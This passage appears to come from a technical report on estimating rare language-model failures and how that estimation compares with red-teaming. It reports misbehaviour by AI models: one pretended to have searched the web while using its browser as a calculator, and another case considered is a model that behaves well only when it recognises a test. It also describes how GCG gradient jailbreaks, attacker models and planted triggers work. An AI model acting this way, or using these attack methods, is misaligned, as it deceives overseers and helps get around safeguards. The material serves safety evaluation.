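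Wang and colleagues' jailbreak test shows how hard it is to separate the estimator's accuracy from the judge's. Llama-Guard-3-8B supplied both the verdicts and the score, so the reported 2.6% error measures agreement with Llama-Guard and doesn't account for any responses it misjudged. The reference values also assume that harmless users contribute almost no flagged responses. With one attacker per 1,000 users, if Llama-Guard flagged one in 10,000 responses to harmless users, the true rate of flags would be 40% to 200% higher than the reference.

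A guided search can make false alarms a bigger problem if it uses the judge's rating as its score. Each level keeps the outputs that the judge rates highest, including those it overrates. In the one-in-a-million example, a final population of 1,000 flagged outputs would contain about one real failure on average, and often none. If the false alarms are easier to reach, the search may lose all the real failures. Someone who then reviewed the whole population would find only false alarms and might conclude that the failure never happens.

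Adding a second judge helps only if the two make different mistakes. If two judges each flag one safe output in 1,000 and their errors are independent, they will both flag one safe output in a million, which is still as common as the failure itself. Their errors may well not be independent, because an output strange enough for one model to misjudge could also be misjudged by another.

Choosing a target event that ordinary software can check is safer. RARETRAP counts tokens, Wu and Hilton's benchmark compares a token with a target, and a test of an agent could look for a deleted file. Such events are narrower than "the agent does something harmful", but a fallible judge probably could not give a usable estimate for failures as rare as one in a billion without extensive human review.

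## Comparison with ordinary red-teaming

Most safety testing is *red-teaming*, in which people, other models or an algorithm search for an input that makes the model misbehave. Testers confirm the result and pass it to the developers, without working out how common the failure is. This works because a person can usually judge one output by reading it, even though judging a billion reliably is hard.

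VentureBeat reports that over 400 outside testers spent more than 5,000 hours red-teaming the original GPT-5. Some red-teaming is done through public contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that offers $300,000 in prizes for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

An attacker model automates red-teaming. OpenAI built one, called GPT-Red, to attack its own models. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, OpenAI used GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads), and GPT-Red works too well to release.

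Gradient search needs access to the model's weights. The best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a random string to a harmful request and improves the string one token at a time. Each step uses gradients to rank the possible replacements at a position, then draws a batch of candidates from the best-ranked ones (*ADAPT*, 2026). GCG runs the model on the batch and keeps the best candidate. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) write in *The Attacker Moves Second* that GCG usually takes 500 steps of 512 queries for a 20-token string, or 256,000 queries, which is four times the limit in Wu and Hilton's benchmark. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tries to speed up the search by predicting the gradients instead of computing them. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient attacks on language models unreliable, and write that expert humans routinely outperform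 automated attacks.

### Why an attack success rate is a different number

Red-teaming tests whether any prompt makes the model fail, while estimation measures the total probability of all such prompts under the input distribution D. Finding one failing prompt shows that the model can fail, but not whether it fails on one prompt in a thousand or one in a trillion. Eshra and colleagues note that automated red-teaming recovers extreme failures but loses the probabilistic interpretation because it moves its prompts away from the original distribution.

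Red teams often report a percentage called the *attack success rate*. For example, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are useful for comparing safeguards, but they don't measure how often the models help with chemical weapons in ordinary conversations, because the attacks come from public contests whose entrants are trying to break the models.

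Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that an attack success rate estimates a probability that depends on which requests the attacker makes, under what constraints, and with how many tries. Papers often leave these unclear. In one study they examined, a new attack had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG. But the new attack's figure came from sampling 392 answers per request and counting a success if the most promising one was harmful, while GCG's came from a single answer. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

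They then sent Llama 2 7B Chat a set of harmful requests as written, without any jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each at a very random setting and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge. Some of the requests labeled "harmful" were actually harmless. They found that only one of ten requests meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so.

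The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tries. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most had originally reported rates near zero. The probability of failure on prompts drawn from D doesn't change when attackers improve, unless the tester changes D. Raw counts from public exercises have the same weakness as attack success rates. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a US exercise from late 2024 in which participants tried to get as many violations as possible out of three models, so the total depended on their skill and persistence as well as on the models.

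Wang and colleagues turn a success rate into a forecast by multiplying it by η, the fraction of traffic that consists of such attacks. If one message in 100,000 were an attack like Gray Swan's, a 1.4% success rate would mean 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ successes per message, or 350 a day in a service that handles 2.5 billion messages daily. This method requires an estimate of that fraction, and it assumes that real attackers resemble the ones in the test.

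### What each is good for

A confirmed failure from red-teaming proves that the model can fail, without requiring an input distribution, a score or an assumption about a tail. The judge's error rate hardly matters, because somebody can check each successful attack by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did. Developers can start on a fix the same day. Red-teaming can also find kinds of failure that nobody had thought to define as a target event. For deliberate misuse, the existence of a failing prompt matters more than its probability under D.

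A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. SecurityWeek reports that an external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak (a method that works on nearly any request) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It also reports that shortly after the model's release, a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have got useful information out of it on explosives and other sensitive topics. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't contradict the bounty's result, which was only that the participants found no universal jailbreak.

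The 3/n rule can't give a bound from those 1,000 hours because the attempts weren't independent draws from any stated distribution. It could apply to the testers if a company chose them at random. If 400 randomly chosen testers all failed, the company could be 95% confident that at most 0.75% of the population they came from would succeed with the same effort. In a population of a million, that could be as many as 7,500 people.

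A red team can also report how much an attack costs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, tested whether four models could be made to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not break those of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. For deliberate misuse, this cost seems more informative than a probability under D, but it has no bearing on accidents.

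For accidents, knowing only whether a model can fail is often not enough to decide what to do. A red team might break two models, one that fails on one message in 10,000 and another that fails on one in a billion. With 2.5 billion messages a day, the first would fail 250,000 times daily and the second two or three times. Depending on how bad the failure is, a developer might reasonably release the second but not the first. Estimates can also show whether a fix worked. If a fix makes the first model's failures 100 times rarer, a red team may still find one and report the same result as before. A million plain samples would contain about 100 failures before the fix and about one after it.

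Eshra and colleagues suggest combining the two by training on the failing prompts that RARETRAP collects and then estimating the same probability again, though they haven't tested this. The second estimate should include a new search for failing prompts, because the training might only fix the model's behavior on the prompts already found. A proposal distribution built around those prompts would then give a low estimate even if other prompts still triggered the failure.

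Jones and colleagues point out that searching by optimisation can err in both directions, including by finding failures too rare ever to come up in practice. If D draws 20 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000, any particular string has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Finding one working string doesn't show whether it is the only one or whether one string in a million works. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* includes what amounts to a very small plain-sampling test, with one random string per request. Random strings did not account for the attack's success, but the test was too small to show how rare the working ones are.

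An optimiser can also miss failures by searching the wrong kind of input. A search over strings added to the end of a request won't find a failure that needs a long conversation. Even with the right kind of input, the optimiser may get stuck on a prompt that is better than similar prompts but not the best overall.

Estimates can also help direct the search. Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide whether a red team with a fixed budget should generate prompts with a cheap attacker model or with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. The forecasts were right about which model to use in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Where the choice made more than a hundredfold difference, they were right 79% of the time.

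### Turning a search into an estimate

Wu and Hilton observe that any red-teaming method becomes an importance-sampling method if the tester can compute the importance weights. Computing them requires D(x) and Q(x), which here is the probability that the search would produce the prompt x.

An attacker model suits this method well because it writes a prompt one token at a time, so Q(x) is the product of its token probabilities. If D is the output distribution of another language model, computing D(x) takes one more pass. The tester has to count attacks that don't trigger a failure as zeros instead of discarding them. The tester must also let the attacker sample unlikely tokens, since otherwise Q could give zero probability to some prompts that do trigger a failure.

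The attacker can learn from its failures as it goes. Each new prompt is then drawn from a proposal distribution that depends on the earlier attempts, but each weighted result is still unbiased. Their mean is also unbiased, provided the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance. Stopping at the first success would bias the estimate upward.

The weights also reduce the contribution of failures that are too rare to matter. If each token of a 200-token attack is half as likely under D as under the attacker, the weight is 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, and the failure adds practically nothing to the estimate. This is correct for that prompt, but if the attacker writes only such prompts, the estimate will be near zero even if the model also fails on ordinary ones.

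GCG can't serve as the proposal without modification, because it keeps the best candidate from each batch, which makes the probability that it ends on a particular string hard to compute. MHIS avoids this problem by replacing the greedy choice with a random rule for accepting swaps. Nobody can write down the probability that a human tester would type a given prompt, but a tester could train a language model on the prompts from a contest and use that model as the proposal, with some draws from D mixed in.

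If D is known, any search that finds a failing prompt x also gives a lower bound on p, which is D(x). In the three-token example this bound is only 10⁻³⁰, because x is one particular sequence of ten tokens. But the tester can replace each token in turn with ten random alternatives, which takes 100 runs, and see that only the first three positions matter. This raises the bound to 10⁻⁹, the exact value of p. If the model had a second trigger, the bound would still hold but would leave out that trigger's contribution to p.

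### Training against the estimate

A developer could also train the model to make the estimate smaller. Suppose outputs are random, so that each prompt has a fixed-prompt probability r(x) that changes smoothly with the model's weights. The importance-sampling estimate is the average of w(x)r(x) over the sampled prompts, and its gradient with respect to the model's weights is

(1/n) × [ w(x₁)∇r(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)∇r(xₙ) ].

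Since ∇r(x) equals r(x) times the gradient of its logarithm, prompts on which the model almost never fails contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The training signal comes from the failing prompts, so the method is essentially adversarial training with an importance weight, which concentrates training on failures that are common under D. If the search finds no failures, the gradient is practically zero and training barely changes the model.

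Activation extrapolation is different because it can give a positive estimate, which can then be reduced, before anyone has found a failure. Wu and Hilton note that it does not correspond to any red-teaming method. The most similar method they mention is latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's activations instead of its inputs and so can work even when searching for inputs is hard.

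Wu and Hilton didn't train a model this way. Such training could lower the estimate without lowering the true probability, because the optimiser might find weights for which QLD's independence assumption is badly wrong in a way that makes the estimate too low. A developer would need another check on the trained model, and red-teaming is an obvious candidate.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment Simulation is OpenAI's attempt to make testing resemble ordinary use (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers take recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast of the rate after release. The method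 is plain sampling, with recent traffic as the distribution D.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares simulated deployment with the company's existing tests, which use prompts that caused trouble in the past. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the existing tests. The simulation's median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Its advantage over assuming that the previous model's rates would continue was less clear. For GPT-5.4, that assumption did better in 9 of the 20 categories, mostly ones where little had changed.

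The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2. They trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which is reassuring about shifts in D, at least between one model and its successor.

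Replaying real conversations also makes a test harder to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly all of the traditional tests. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have much less evidence that it was being tested.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely and correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling. They add that even this would miss failures that arise from a model's new abilities and that old conversations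 don't bring out. OpenAI therefore presents the method as a complement to red-teaming.

The table compares these approaches with the estimators.

| Approach | What it needs | What it returns | What an empty result means | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming by people | Skilled testers and time | Confirmed failures | These testers found nothing | Triggers nobody thinks to try |
| Attacker models and gradient search | Computing, a measure of success and, for gradient search, the weights | Failing prompts and a success rate for chosen goals | This search found nothing | The wrong kind of input, or no gradual signal to follow |
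| Deployment Simulation | Recent conversations and a reliable judge | Rates in ordinary use | The rate on that traffic is probably below 3/n | Failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000, and new kinds of use |
| Importance sampling and splitting | A stated D, and a score or proposal that leads to failures | A probability and failing prompts | Very little, unless some draws came from D | Triggers off the search path |
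| Activation extrapolation | Internal activations and an assumption about their tail | A probability, with no failing prompt | Estimates are rarely zero, and a low one is only as good as the assumption | Triggers that leave no trace in the recorded activations |

### One budget, three triggers

Suppose a tester can run the model 65,536 times on the three-token example, and the model responds to parts of its trigger in one of three ways.

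If any single trigger token in its correct position causes the failure half the time, p is about 1.5 × 10⁻³. Plain sampling will then produce about 98 failures and estimate p with a 10% error. A red team drawing prompts at random would need about 700 to find its first failure, and could use the rest of the budget to test fixes.

Now suppose that only the full triple causes the failure, but each matching token makes the bad output visibly more likely. Plain sampling will almost certainly find no failures, so it supports only an upper bound of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Splitting, with levels at one, two and three matches, should produce about 15 successes per level. Its estimate will be near 10⁻⁹, with an error of about 45%, or somewhat more because the samples are correlated.

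Gradient search may do even better here. If the gradients place each trigger token among the 256 best for its position, and each step tries 512 swaps drawn from those, GCG needs about 11 steps on average to assemble the triple, or 5,600 runs. Another 100 runs show which positions matter, which is enough to calculate the failure probability as exactly 10⁻⁹. This works because the failure has one simple cause. If thousands of unrelated phrases could trigger it, the search would find one and the bound would cover only that phrase. Splitting could still estimate the total probability, provided its walks reached all the main kinds of phrase.

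In the last case the model reacts only to the complete triple, so guided search is no more likely to find it than plain sampling. Plain sampling does give the tester a valid upper bound, though that bound is 46,000 times the true value. A red team that knew something about who planted the trigger might do better, and so might a tester who used the runs to get the model to leak its training data, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did.
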